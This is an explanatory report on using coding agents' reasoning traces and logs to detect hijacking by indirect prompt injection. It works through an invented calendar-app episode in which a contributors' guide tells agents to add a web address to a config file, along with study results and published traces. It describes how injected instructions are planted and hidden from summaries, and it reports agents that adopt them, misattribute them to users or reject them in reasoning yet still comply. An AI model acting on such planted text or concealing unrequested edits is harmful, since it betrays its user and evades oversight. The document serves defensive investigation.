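# Reasoning traces as evidence that a coding agent has been hijacked by prompt injection

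## How text in a repository can hijack a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading and changing files, running commands and fetching web pages until it has an answer for its user. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than the user, some of whom may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent will read, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. What the text asks the agent to do is called the injected instruction. Researchers call this kind of injection indirect because the text arrives through a document or a tool rather than from the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that con artists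 use on people, more than blunt commands to override earlier instructions.

Many current agents also write out some reasoning before they act. Whether that reasoning reveals a hijack depends on where it comes in the agent's work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs the loop. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command. The harness, rather than the model, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

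In Bolin's worked example, the model's first response contains reasoning followed by a tool call. The harness adds both back to the prompt along with the tool's output, so the order is request, reasoning, tool call, tool output, further reasoning, next tool call.

Each new prompt also begins with the previous one, unchanged, which saves computation. Text that enters at one step therefore stays in the model's input at every later step, at least until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with something shorter. So a planted line that the agent reads early can take effect many calls later.

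### An invented episode

In this invented and harmless example, a programmer maintains a small calendar application. A test of its date parser, the code that turns typed dates into stored ones, has started to fail, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. The repository's contributors' guide is mostly ordinary advice, including a request to record every fix in the changelog. But one line is an instruction for AI agents to add a web address to the project's configuration file. The address has nothing to do with dates or tests, and the programmer does not know the line is there.

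The run goes like this:

1. The agent runs the tests and sees the date-parsing test fail.
2. It opens the contributors' guide to learn the project's conventions.
3. It opens the date parser and finds that the code swaps day and month.
4. It corrects the parser and records the fix in the changelog.
5. It runs the tests again, and they pass.
6. It reports back to the programmer.

Apart from the guide and the changelog, this sequence is close to the one Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives for a request to fix failing tests. Step 2 is the exposure point, where the injected text first enters the agent's context (the text the model can see). After that, the agent may or may not also edit the configuration file, and its reasoning may or may not mention the line about the address.

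### One stream of text, with labels

The agent's context mixes text with very different levels of authority. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's context holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs and system instructions. Before the model processes any of it, software converts it all into one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. So the programmer's request about the failing test and the planted line about the address reach the model as tokens in the same sequence.

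Role labels are meant to keep the two apart. Each message has a label showing where it came from. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out what the labels should mean.

| Label | Where the text comes from | Authority of instructions in it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Highest of the message types |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Below system |
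| User | The person who makes the request, or data the application supplies | Below developer |
| Assistant | The model's own earlier output | None |
| Tool | Output of a program, such as a file's contents or a fetched page | None by default |

The application attaches the label, and the model cannot change it. Under the Model Spec, a model should treat an instruction inside a tool's output as information, not as an order. If that were the whole rule, the planted line in the contributors' guide would have no authority over the agent, because the guide arrives as tool output.

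But a coding agent shouldn't ignore everything it reads in files, because users want it to follow the project's conventions, which are written there. OpenAI says that a user who asks for a new feature implicitly delegates some authority to the project's README, its agent-instruction files and relevant code comments. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In the remaining cases, it should act on its best guess and say so.

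By that standard, the agent in the episode should write the changelog entry and leave the address alone. Both requests are in the same file, under the same label, and the programmer typed neither. They differ only in content, so even a model that followed every label perfectly could not use the labels to decide which request to carry out.

Labels also identify the channel that text came through, not who wrote it, so text the user never wrote can appear close to text she did. Claude Code adds a project's instruction file to the conversation alongside the user's own messages. Codex gathers standing "user instructions" from several sources and, as Bolin shows, puts them under the user label.

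This report uses the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Every version describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Models learn to respect the labels in training, and they do confuse one source with another.

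### Where planted text comes in

Agent-instruction files are the most direct way for text in a repository to hijack a coding agent. A project keeps these instructions in a plain text file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, showed that a malicious software dependency could write such a file and redirect Codex with it. OpenAI replied that this added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. The reply is partly right, since code already running on a machine can do damage without an agent. But the agent adds an unrequested change to the user's own code, within work that looks finished.

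A hostile instruction file can also come from outside the project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, where websites can save files without a click from the user. In the firm's tests, Codex ran the program the file pointed to in more than 90% of attempts. The Model Spec illustrates degrees of trust by saying that an AGENTS.md in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder. The file Forever found had the more trusted filename but was in the less trusted location.

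Ordinary project text, such as a README, a contributors' guide, a code comment or a configuration file, can also carry an injected instruction. An attacker usually has to get a change accepted to place one in somebody else's project. Issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with discussion attached) are easier to use, because strangers can write them on a public repository. SecurityWeek reported that an attack through pull-request titles, issue text and comments worked against agents from three vendors.

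Error reports are a less obvious source of injected instructions. Many companies collect crash reports from their software in a monitoring service, and developers ask agents to read the reports and fix the problems. In June 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reported that the firm Tenet Security had planted instructions in such reports and got popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, to carry them out 85% of the time. Web pages are the last source. An agent that looks up documentation or an error message may land on a page written by anyone, and OpenAI's guidance is that a model should give a random web page no trust.

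### What the model writes between reading and acting

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before a tool call or a reply. Providers differ in how much of it they show. In Bolin's example, the reasoning item consists of a readable summary and an encrypted block, so the person running the agent sees only the summary. OpenAI says it hides the full trace because the text may contain content that breaks the company's own rules for its models, and because competitors could learn from it.

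The trace is attractive as evidence because the agent produces it between reading a file and acting. Suppose the agent in the episode opens the contributors' guide at step 2 and, two calls later, adds the address to the configuration file. If the trace between those steps includes a statement that the project requires AI agents to register this address, an investigator has a link between the planted line and the edit that neither the guide nor the edit supplies alone.

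The agent's closing message is a much weaker source, since an attacker can try to control it. The attack in NVIDIA's demonstration was also meant to keep the unrequested change out of the pull-request summary. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a public competition around this problem, reasoning that users tend to see only the final response. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

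Dziemian and colleagues are also sceptical about reading traces. They argue that traces are too long and tangled for this to work well in practice, and that the leading providers typically withhold the raw text. Length is a serious obstacle for a person but less of one for a program, while lack of access is harder to get round. In addition, the planted line is already in the model's input when it writes its reasoning at step 3. The same possibly compromised process therefore produces both the trace and the action, and nothing in the loop requires the model to mention everything that shaped its next call.

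### Did it reach the agent, did the agent adopt it, did harm follow?

Reports of attacks often run these questions together, and a trace helps with them very unequally.

If the tool outputs include the contributors' guide with the planted line in it, the line reached the agent, however the agent interpreted it. Figures for exposure are weaker evidence that planted text reached an agent. Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations whose error-reporting set-up would accept entries from outsiders, but this does not show that anyone had planted text there or that an agent had read any.

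Adoption means that the agent takes the injected instruction as something it should carry out. The trace can help most here, because adoption happens inside the model and leaves no file behind. A hijack occurs when the agent takes an action that serves the injected instruction and that the user did not ask for. Adoption and hijacking usually occur together, but not always. If the agent resolves to add the address but then finds the configuration file locked, it has adopted the instruction without being hijacked.

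The harm a hijack does depends on what surrounds the agent. If nothing in the calendar application reads the new entry, the edit is still a hijack but does no damage. The agent's permissions also affect the harm. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In its automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but the sandbox does not cover tools the user adds from elsewhere. On the computer of Forever's customer, the firm's security software stopped the attempt to install the package.

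The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal, but studies define that goal differently. In the competition, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below Tenet's 85% and Forever's 90%. Part of the gap arises because the competition's organisers required both the harmful action and a suitable final reply in 32 of the 41 scenarios. If an agent did the damage and then admitted it, they counted the attack as a failure. The rate of hijacks in those scenarios must therefore have been at least as high as the reported rate, and was probably higher.

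The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, submitted about 68,000 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is roughly 3% of attempts or 13% of submissions. Neither percentage is a reliable success rate, because many attempts were first drafts and participants chose what to submit after seeing how the agent had responded. Forever and Tenet, by contrast, reported on attacks that they had already got to work. Both sell protection against such attacks and produced the figures themselves. Forever's figures also depend on the product. A different file, written for Claude Code, succeeded about half the time.

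These percentages don't estimate how often agents are hijacked in everyday use. Competitors could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also turned reasoning off for ten of the thirteen models, to keep the comparison fair to models without it, so most of the successful attacks produced no reasoning trace.

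## What to record of an agent's reasoning

Whoever sets up a coding agent determines how much of its reasoning an investigator can later read. The choice of model matters most, but settings also matter because the newest hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return no readable reasoning to the calling program by default.

### Full text, summaries, encrypted blocks, nothing

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the full text of their reasoning. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide to its own open-weight models, describes their raw reasoning as material for analysis and safety research. These models can also make tool calls in the middle of their reasoning, so the text and the actions form a single record. The drawbacks are that there are fewer models to choose from and that developers must run the model themselves or find a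 company that will.

OpenAI offers a summary of its hosted models' reasoning but never the raw text. Claude also provides a summary, and no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Google's interface returns a series of thought steps. Each step has a required encrypted signature and an optional summary, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Model | Most that a person can read | What comes back by default |
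|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, such as gpt-oss | Full text | Full text |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary, where the model supports one | No summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | Summary | A block with an empty text field |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older | Summary, often with fuller opening lines | Summary, if thinking is on |
| Google's Gemini models | Summary, if the model reasoned enough to produce one | No summary |

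Turning summaries on costs little, because Anthropic and Google charge for the full reasoning whether or not the customer sees any of it. Anthropic says the benefit of hiding the reasoning is that the reply starts to arrive sooner. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can turn summaries on.

Only the provider can read the encrypted blocks. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening his own session log to read the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The signature is still worth keeping because it holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When a program sends it back, Anthropic's servers can decrypt it so the model can continue where it left off.

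Sometimes the reasoning text is missing for reasons unrelated to the display setting. Claude can skip thinking on an easy request, and if a developer switches thinking on or off partway through a run of tool calls, the service silently disables it for that request. Anthropic also replaces some passages with an encrypted block for safety reasons. Google's *Thinking* warns that a model may answer without thinking even when the developer has asked for thoughts.

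An investigator can often tell whether a model's reasoning was hidden or the model did not reason at all. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so a positive count with no text means the reasoning was hidden. With Claude, an empty reasoning block means the reasoning was hidden, and a missing block usually means there was none. If an agent is hijacked in a run with hidden reasoning, nobody knows whether the trace mentioned the injected instruction, so the run belongs in a separate count from silent compliance.

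Asking the agent to write its reasoning into its reply is a poor workaround because several recent Claude models may refuse, and Anthropic has a named refusal category for such requests.

### What a summary can drop

A different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says they preserve the "key ideas", but it gives no figure for how often they leave something out. What counts as a key idea also depends on the reader, and for most users of a coding agent it is the bug they want fixed.

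Suppose the agent in the calendar episode opens the contributors' guide and writes: "There's also a rule that AI agents must add this address to the configuration file. Odd, nothing to do with the date test, but it's in the project guide, so I'll do it after the fix." An accurate summary of several pages of such reasoning might be: "Reviewed project conventions, found that the parser swaps day and month, planned the fix and related edits." This summary omits the address, the agent's doubt, and the connection between the edit and a particular line in the guide, so an investigator would have to guess what "related edits" meant.

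The original wording matters because a copied phrase can link a passage of reasoning to the planted text. A summariser that paraphrases removes that link. It can also merge two passages that the agent wrote at different times, which makes it harder to tell when the agent changed its plan.

An investigator who counts silent compliance from summaries will tend to overcount it, because some full traces will contain mentions of the instruction that the summaries omit. The count could be too low only if the summariser added mentions that were not in the full traces.

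Summaries are also easy to mistake for the reasoning itself. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is in the first person and includes a plan to keep the answer brief. A log should therefore record which form of reasoning it holds. Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, addressed to the person watching. With summaries switched on, these updates come back in the same kind of block as the reasoning and cannot be distinguished from it. Because a progress update is closer to the closing message than to private reasoning, an investigator should give unlabelled text of this kind less weight.

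### What to keep alongside the reasoning

Even a full trace proves little without a record of what the agent had read and what it then did. Claude Code already saves much of this. Pearce, in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, lists the user's prompts, the files the model read or edited, and every tool call with its result, all in one local file per session. A log meant to serve as evidence should have the following:

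- The exact output of each tool, as the model received it. A filename or web address is not enough, because the file or page may have changed since. If the harness cuts long outputs short, the log should hold the shortened version, since a planted line beyond the cut never reached the model.
- Each tool call with its full arguments. "Edited a file" describes both the repair of the date parser and the unrequested change to the configuration. The arguments show which file the agent changed and what it put there.
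- Order and time. Reasoning from before the exposure point cannot be a response to the planted text. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description of the log files, lists a timestamp and a link to the preceding message on every line. Timestamps also let an investigator match the log against outside records, such as network traffic.
- The user's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. Without the full request, an investigator cannot tell whether the user asked for a given action.
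- The model behind each response, and its settings. An application may switch models partway through a conversation, for example when a safety classifier blocks a request. OpenAI lets developers change the reasoning effort midway too, but the response goes on reporting the original level, so the log must include the change itself.
- Sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token. They matter most for open-weight models. The newest Claude models reject any value but the default, and from the API version of 21 October 2026 Anthropic's interface rejects requests that set them at all.
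- The version of the agent program and the state of the repository. Claude Code's log names the version and the Git branch, but a branch moves as people add to it. The exact commit and any uncommitted changes are safer.
- The encrypted reasoning blocks, unaltered and in their original order, along with the token counts.

The history before and after compaction needs more care. In compaction, the harness or the provider automatically replaces older material with a summary. In the calendar episode, compaction might remove the contributors' guide from the context but keep "project rule: register the address in the configuration file" in the summary. The agent would then still have the injected instruction, with no sign of where it came from.

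Compaction can also change the label on the planted line. In the simplest method that Anthropic recommends to developers, the program puts the summary and the next instruction in one message under the user label. The planted line first arrived as tool output, but it could then reach the model under the user label. An investigator who had only the later history might reasonably conclude that the programmer had asked for the address, whereas the earlier history would show that the line came from tool output.

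Compaction on the provider's servers is harder to follow because the program's record no longer matches what the model saw. Anthropic can clear old tool results from the model's context while the program's request still includes them. The item OpenAI returns after compaction contains encrypted content, so the operator may be unable to read what replaced the old history. The log should include the list of reasoning blocks removed from each request, which both companies can provide, though Anthropic requires the developer to ask for it.

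### Why reruns need an exact record

A good log lets an investigator restart an episode from a chosen step. The program sends the model the recorded history up to that step, either unchanged or with the planted line removed, and lets it continue. This helps establish whether the line caused the action, but any accidental difference between the original and the rerun spoils the comparison. Software that drops empty fields or unfamiliar types of block can introduce such differences, and Anthropic warns developers against passing responses through it.

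A rerun also needs the repository as it was in the original run. Recorded tool outputs can be reused only while the model makes the same calls as before. If the model opens a different file, the tools need a copy of the project as it stood at that point in the original run.

Providers of hosted models now also restrict deliberate edits. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows a rewritten tool result. Anthropic applies a similar check to several recent Claude models and lets the developer choose whether it rejects the request or drops the affected blocks. Both companies present this as protection against distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the restriction covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only new accounts on Claude Opus 5.5 and some other models.

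In the calendar episode, this affects where a rerun can start. If the investigator removes the planted line from the guide and restarts after the parser fix, the model loses the reasoning it wrote between reading the guide and making the fix. Restarting right after the model opened the guide avoids this loss, because all the reasoning up to that point comes before the edited text. OpenAI does let the investigator delete a whole item, such as the complete tool output, without removing later reasoning. But that reasoning may already contain a decision to add the address, in which case deleting the guide would not undo its influence.

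An outside investigator may need the customer to do the rerun, because some reasoning can't be reused from another account. Reasoning blocks from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. OpenAI discards reasoning items that move to another organisation, and from GPT-6.2 it also discards them when the end-user identifier changes. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, and the investigator can edit any part of the history, including the reasoning.

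### Traces that contain secrets

A complete log also contains whatever the agent has seen. In a November 2026 test, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (*I Think, Therefore I Attack*) gave three open-weight models a fictional database of 150 bank customers, told them to keep the personal details private, and then sent them messages meant to extract the details. They counted a leak whenever a complete value from the database appeared word for word in the reasoning or the reply.

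Of 6,000 runs, 629 leaked protected values. The values appeared only in the reply in 67.7% of those runs, in both the reply and the reasoning in 11.4%, and only in the reasoning in 20.8%. A filter that checked only replies would have missed the reasoning-only leaks. Their share varied with the model and the form of the attack, and reached 33.7% for Qwen3.8-27B in one condition. Some models identified a probable attack but still wrote out the protected information while reasoning about it, so a trace can contain that information even when the reply is a clean refusal.

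These percentages do not apply to coding agents, because the attacks came in the user's own message, the models had no tools, and the database was in their context from the start. But a coding agent that has opened a file of passwords also has secrets in its context, and they can appear in its reasoning.

The tool outputs are a more certain source of secrets. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a credentials file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the session log. Claude Code does not encrypt these logs, so only the computer's file permissions protect them. Copying a log to a shared folder for analysis also copies any credentials in it.

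A trace can contain secrets the agent has read, so an organisation should protect it as carefully as the most sensitive material the agent can open. Illendula and colleagues recommend that security filters scan the reasoning as well as the reply, though customers cannot scan reasoning that the provider has encrypted. Deleting secrets from the log would weaken it as evidence, because the text would no longer match what the model read. Instead, the organisation can keep the exact original encrypted, with access for a few named people, and give everyone else a redacted copy. An outside detector service should also get the redacted copy, since the original would expose the secrets to it.

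How long to keep the logs is a harder choice. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default (Willison, 2025; tsukuboshi, 2026), so a team that learns of a poisoned file six weeks later may find the evidence gone. The user can extend this period with a single setting, `cleanupPeriodDays`, and the logs take up little disk space (Willison's came to 379 megabytes). The main drawback of keeping logs longer is that old credentials in them stay exposed for longer, which is a reason to replace any credential that appears in a log the team keeps.

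A log of an attack contains the injected instruction. Another coding agent that reviews the log will read that instruction too, so it should not have the permissions needed to carry it out.

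## Telling an agent that noticed an injection from one that adopted it

An agent has noticed an injection if its reasoning trace mentions the injected instruction at all. Whether it has also adopted the instruction depends on what it writes and does afterwards, because an agent can write the same sentence about the instruction just before following it or just before warning the user. A complete log lets an investigator see what the agent had just read before each passage of reasoning and what it did next.

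### Reading a trace by hand

The steps follow the order of the run:

1. Find the exposure point. Search the tool outputs for the planted line and mark the first step at which it is in the agent's context. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, start from the same place, because nobody watching the agent could see the injection any earlier. If the planted text is still unknown, take the most distinctive value in the suspicious action, such as a web address, and search backwards for the tool output that introduced it.
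2. Find the first mention. Search the later reasoning for the address, the name of the configuration file and looser phrases such as "the note for agents". A mention in the closing message does not count as one in the reasoning. If the provider hid the reasoning, go straight to the last step.
3. See whom the agent credits: the user, the project, an unknown third party or nobody. Then check the claim against the user's actual request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a defence that reviews risky tool calls, treats false credit as part of a known attack pattern, in which an agent follows an instruction it has read but claims the value came from the user's prompt.
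4. See whether the request enters the plan. "The guide also mentions an address" is an observation, while "I'll add the address after the fix" is a commitment. Agents revise their plans, so the last version before the tool call is the one to use.
5. Compare the plan with the next tool call, then with every later call that changes something. Check the arguments as well as the name of the tool.

An agent's tool call is stronger evidence of whether it adopted an injection than anything it wrote beforehand. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to label runs. Its benchmark has 90 cases in which planted text is meant to distort a task the agent is already doing, for example by citing a false refund amount in a customer dispute. A judge model checks whether the attacker's value reached the tool call or document that the attack targeted. If it did, the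 judge labels the run "followed", even if the reasoning never mentions the planted text. Otherwise, the judge uses the reasoning to separate runs in which the agent considered the text and rejected it from runs with no visible reaction. The judge's instructions also forbid guessing whether the agent silently considered the text, which is a good rule for human readers too.

Deciding whether a call serves the injected instruction takes some care. Jia and colleagues count a run as complying if, after the exposure point, the agent makes a call that changes something and contains an identifier belonging to the attacker, such as an account number or web address. They exclude values the user supplied and text the agent copied word for word. Their rule also catches partial compliance, such as a payment to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. Their benchmark's own check misses such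 payments because it requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full.

An action that the user's task requires anyway is not evidence of a hijack. In some of the messaging tasks that Jia and colleagues used, the agent had to read every channel to do what the user asked. This was also the first step of the injected goal, and model judges raised false alarms over it.

### Five classes of reasoning

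The invented traces in the table below come from the calendar episode, after the agent has opened the contributors' guide.

| Class | Invented reasoning | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and refused | "The guide tells AI agents to add a web address to the configuration. That has nothing to do with the date test, and the user didn't ask for it. I'll leave it alone and mention it at the end." | The line reached the agent, which had not adopted it at this point. The later calls have to confirm the refusal. |
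| Noticed and credited to the user | "The user also wants this address in the configuration file. I'll add it once the tests pass." | Adoption, with a mistake about the source that the user's request exposes. |
| Accepted as a normal step | "Project conventions: a changelog entry for each fix, and the address goes in the configuration file. So fix the parser, update both, rerun the tests." | Adoption, and a link between the guide and any later edit. Whether the agent was wrong to accept depends on who wrote the line. |
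| Noticed and left undecided | "Something here about adding an address to the configuration. Not sure it applies. Parser first." | Noticing only. |
| Never mentioned | "The guide wants fixes in the changelog. The parser swaps day and month, so I'll swap them back and add an entry." | Almost nothing until the tool calls are known. |

These classes describe the reasoning, so the investigator should record the action separately. Suppose the reasoning never mentions the address. If the agent then edits the configuration file, the run is a case of silent compliance, a hijack in which the trace never mentions the injected instruction. If it leaves the file alone, there is no hijack. The class can also change during a run. An undecided agent may accept the instruction three calls later, so the investigator should classify the reasoning just before the relevant call.

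An agent can reject an injected request in its reasoning and still carry it out. Jia and colleagues saw a small model, SmolLM3-3B, write that an injected request was unrelated to its task and then, in the next call, transfer money to the attacker's account. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in tests of a defence that starts the agent's reasoning with a warning about untrusted content. The attack still succeeded, though in only 108 of 4,260 runs. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris. The agent's reasoning picked a restaurant and contained no plan to email anyone, but its next call sent the email that the attacker wanted. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed the hijacking. The researchers had written the warning themselves, however,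 so the cautious opening was not the model's own judgement.

Agents can also refuse an injection without recognising an attack. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model label 442 runs each for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 99% of the runs where these agents resisted, they cited the source the user had designated for the decision. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the planted text suspicious or manipulative in only 43.4% of its resisted runs, and GLM-5 in only 18.0%. A search for words such as "injection" or "suspicious" would miss most refusals. In the calendar episode, "the user only asked about the date test" is enough to classify a trace as a refusal if the agent is writing about the address and leaves the address out.

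An agent that stops work has not necessarily refused the injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in agents, separates four reasons why an agent may stop: it recognises the injection, believes a fake business rule in the planted text, lacks a permission or tool, or runs into a genuine error in its environment. An agent that believes the fake rule has adopted the injection, and if the attacker wanted to block the work, the attack has succeeded. An agent that stops to ask the user about a doubtful line counts as refusing, because it has not obeyed the line. If the programmer then tells it to add the address, it makes the edit at her request.

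When an agent attributes the planted line to the user, the cause may lie outside the model. In the main attack that Jia and colleagues used, the injected instruction was written to look like a message from the user. In one banking run, the agent believed the user had written it, wavered between it and the real request, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Compaction can cause the same confusion by moving the planted line under the user label, even if the attacker didn't disguise it. Before blaming the model for the misattribution, the investigator should check which label the text had when the agent wrote that part of the trace.

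Traces that never mention the planted text are common in runs that end safely. Zhang and colleagues found no visible reaction to the planted text, and no harmful action, in 61.5% of GLM-5's runs and 43.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When they added a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool result, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the planted text fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, and the share with no visible reaction rose to 71.0%.

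*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) offers two explanations for a safe outcome. The agent may reject the injected instruction on principle and say so in its trace, or it may be busy with its task and pass over an instruction that doesn't fit. An agent that merely passes over the instruction has shown no resistance, so one closer to its task might still work. If the trace never mentions the instruction, a reader cannot tell whether the agent considered and dismissed it or never treated it as relevant.

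An agent can also be hijacked after reasoning that looks just as empty. In another banking run that Jia and colleagues describe, the agent spent the first half of its reasoning looking for last month's bill and wondering whether the user's message was a test. That half mentioned neither a password nor the planted text, yet the agent went on to change the account password as the injection instructed. The description doesn't cover the second half, which may have mentioned either one. For classification, the tool call settles whether a hijack took place.

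### Published traces from web agents

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes several real traces that fit these classes. The researchers placed injections in copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted link or button. Attacks succeeded in about 25% of runs across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. The traces show what such reasoning looks like, but not how often a current coding agent produces each kind, because the researchers selected them by hand, the models date from February to August 2025, and the tasks were web errands such as reading email and checking reviews.

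The clearest example of an agent adopting an injection is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had to collect negative reviews of a restaurant. Some reviews contained a fake policy notice. The agent reasoned that the notice was blocking the full reviews and that it had to accept the terms to see them, so it clicked. In an email task, DeepSeek-R1 similarly justified clicking a planted button as a way to reveal the rest of a message. Both agents described the click as a normal step that the user's task required, and neither trace shows any sign of a conflict between the user's request and the page's instructions.

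Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted when the planted text offered a helpful shortcut instead of announcing a policy. It noted that several identical reviews from one person seemed to be steering it to an outside site, told the user that the reviews looked like spam, and did as much of the task as it could. Korgul and colleagues conclude that official-sounding language made this model comply, while friendly language made it suspicious.

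The two traces fit that explanation but can't establish it, because chance alone can reverse the outcome. In two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same injection and set-up, the agent noticed the planted text both times. In one run it decided to click because the page told it to, and in the other it dismissed the link as a distraction. So an investigator can't assume that a model that refused an injection once will refuse it again.

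Korgul and colleagues also report a case of what they call silent compliance, in which GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked the planted button. The log contains no reasoning for the click, but this is only weak evidence that the agent complied without considering the button. OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the agent may have discussed the button in text the researchers never received. The hijack is certain because the log records the click, but the run belongs in the separate count for hidden reasoning. In a different task, GPT-5 passed over a planted policy notice without mentioning it and reported that it had found no discount codes. Both runs show so little reasoning that only the actions distinguish the hijacked run from the safe one.

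### Why a mention says little about the outcome

An agent that discusses an injection early in its reasoning has noticed it, but may still either follow or resist it. Jia and colleagues reran Qwen3 agents many times from the point where the agents first read an injection, and looked at banking situations in which some reruns complied and others resisted. Most of the complying runs and nearly half of the resisting runs discussed the injection, and they did so early in the reasoning.

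A mention of the injection is weak evidence that the agent complied. Suppose that complying and resisting runs are equally common. Even if every complying run discussed the injection, a mention would raise the probability of compliance only from one half to about two thirds, because nearly half of the resisting runs discuss it too. The finding comes from small models and from situations chosen because their outcome varied, so the exact shares won't carry over to a large coding agent. But investigators most need the trace when the outcome varies, since an agent that always complies or never does is easier to predict without it.

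Recognising the danger is a stronger sign than a bare mention, but it also falls well short of a refusal. Dong and colleagues had a model judge 634 single turns in which an agent had just received an injection. The judge saw only the reasoning and tool call from that turn:

| Reasoning and tool call in the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognised the risk but made no successful defensive response | 298 | 47.0% |
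| The agent did not consider an injection or a conflict with its task | 196 | 30.9% |
| The agent made a defensive judgement and its action was safe | 140 | 22.1% |

The agent recognised the risk in 438 of these turns, and in 68% of those it failed to defend itself effectively. That 68% includes weak responses as well as actions that advanced the attack, so it is not a hijack rate. The researchers used only turns that a detector had already flagged from the model's internal states, so the sample is not random.

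Reasoning and action together were much more informative. When an agent made a defensive judgement and also acted safely in the same turn, the attack on that run eventually failed 92.9% of the time. But an agent can refuse an instruction at one step and follow it later, so the reading procedure continues to the end of the run. Only 47.8% of turns from runs in which the attack failed had this combination, so its absence was weak evidence that the attack would succeed.

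In the calendar episode, an investigator who finds a sentence about the address should therefore check the next plan and the next tool call before deciding the case. The agent might write "Odd, an instruction for AI agents" and then either warn the programmer or edit the configuration file.

### Instruction files that agents are supposed to follow

An agent obeying a genuine AGENTS.md file can produce the same trace as one obeying a line planted by an attacker. In both cases, the agent reads a rule, attributes it to the project, adds it to its plan and carries it out. This ambiguity mostly affects traces in which the agent accepts the instruction as a normal step, because nothing in them looks out of place.

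Zhang and colleagues count outside content as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, regardless of its wording. In one of their settings, the agent works for the maintainers of an open-source repository, and the attackers are outside contributors. The maintainers' decisions about the project outrank what contributors write. System-generated signals, such as test results and permission levels, outrank anyone's claims about the same facts.

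To apply this to the calendar episode, the investigator has to look outside the trace to find who added the line about the address. The project's version history should show the change and the account that made it. If the programmer added the line herself last year because a tool needs the address, the edit follows a project rule and the agent behaved properly. If the line arrived in a stranger's pull request that nobody read closely, the same reasoning shows that the agent adopted an injected instruction. The file's name and location don't show whether the line is legitimate, since a malicious dependency can also write an instruction file, as NVIDIA's red team demonstrated.

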